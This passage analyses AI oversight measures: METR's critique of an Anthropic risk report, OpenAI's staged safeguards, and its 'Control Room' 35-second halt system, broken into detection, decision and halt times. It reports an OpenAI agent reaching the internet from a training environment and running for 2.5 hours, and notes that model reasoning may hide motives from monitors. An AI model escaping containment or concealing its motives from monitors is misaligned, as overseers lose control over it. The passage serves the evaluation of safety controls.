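METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose such methods give a verdict of "low risk" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. The verdict is then only 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.3 times as likely when the risk is low as when it is high, so it is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of a public report cannot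 make that correction, which is a good argument for giving outside reviewers more access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use. Researchers contain the model in isolated environments during development, monitor it closely when staff use it, and protect against misuse once the public has access. This is better than a threshold that applies only at release, because the incidents began in the research stage. There is a published figure for the time it takes to stop a model, but not for most of the other safeguards.

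OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each time a research job requests more model output, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run. Output also stops if the system fails. Engineers can test the 35-second limit by issuing stop orders and timing the results, which makes it a clearer criterion than a promise to act "quickly".

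The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do:

time at risk = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

In an earlier incident, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). An agent that acts every five seconds would take 1,800 actions in that time, but only seven in 35 seconds. However, a faster halt would have made little difference if most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop the agent. OpenAI uses other models to watch for problems, partly by reading the monitored models' reasoning. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always reflect its motives. Detection may therefore be the least certain of the three terms.

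The limit also seems to reflect what the system can currently do rather than how much harm is tolerable. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay to a layer of stored permissions and adds that OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. To derive a limit from harm, analysts would start with how quickly an agent could cause serious harm. If an agent could break into an outside system within ten minutes of going online, detection, decision and halt together would have to take less than ten minutes. A halt time of 35 seconds would leave 9 minutes and 25 seconds to notice the problem and decide. OpenAI could also test that figure by connecting a harmless agent to a fake outside network without warning the people on duty.
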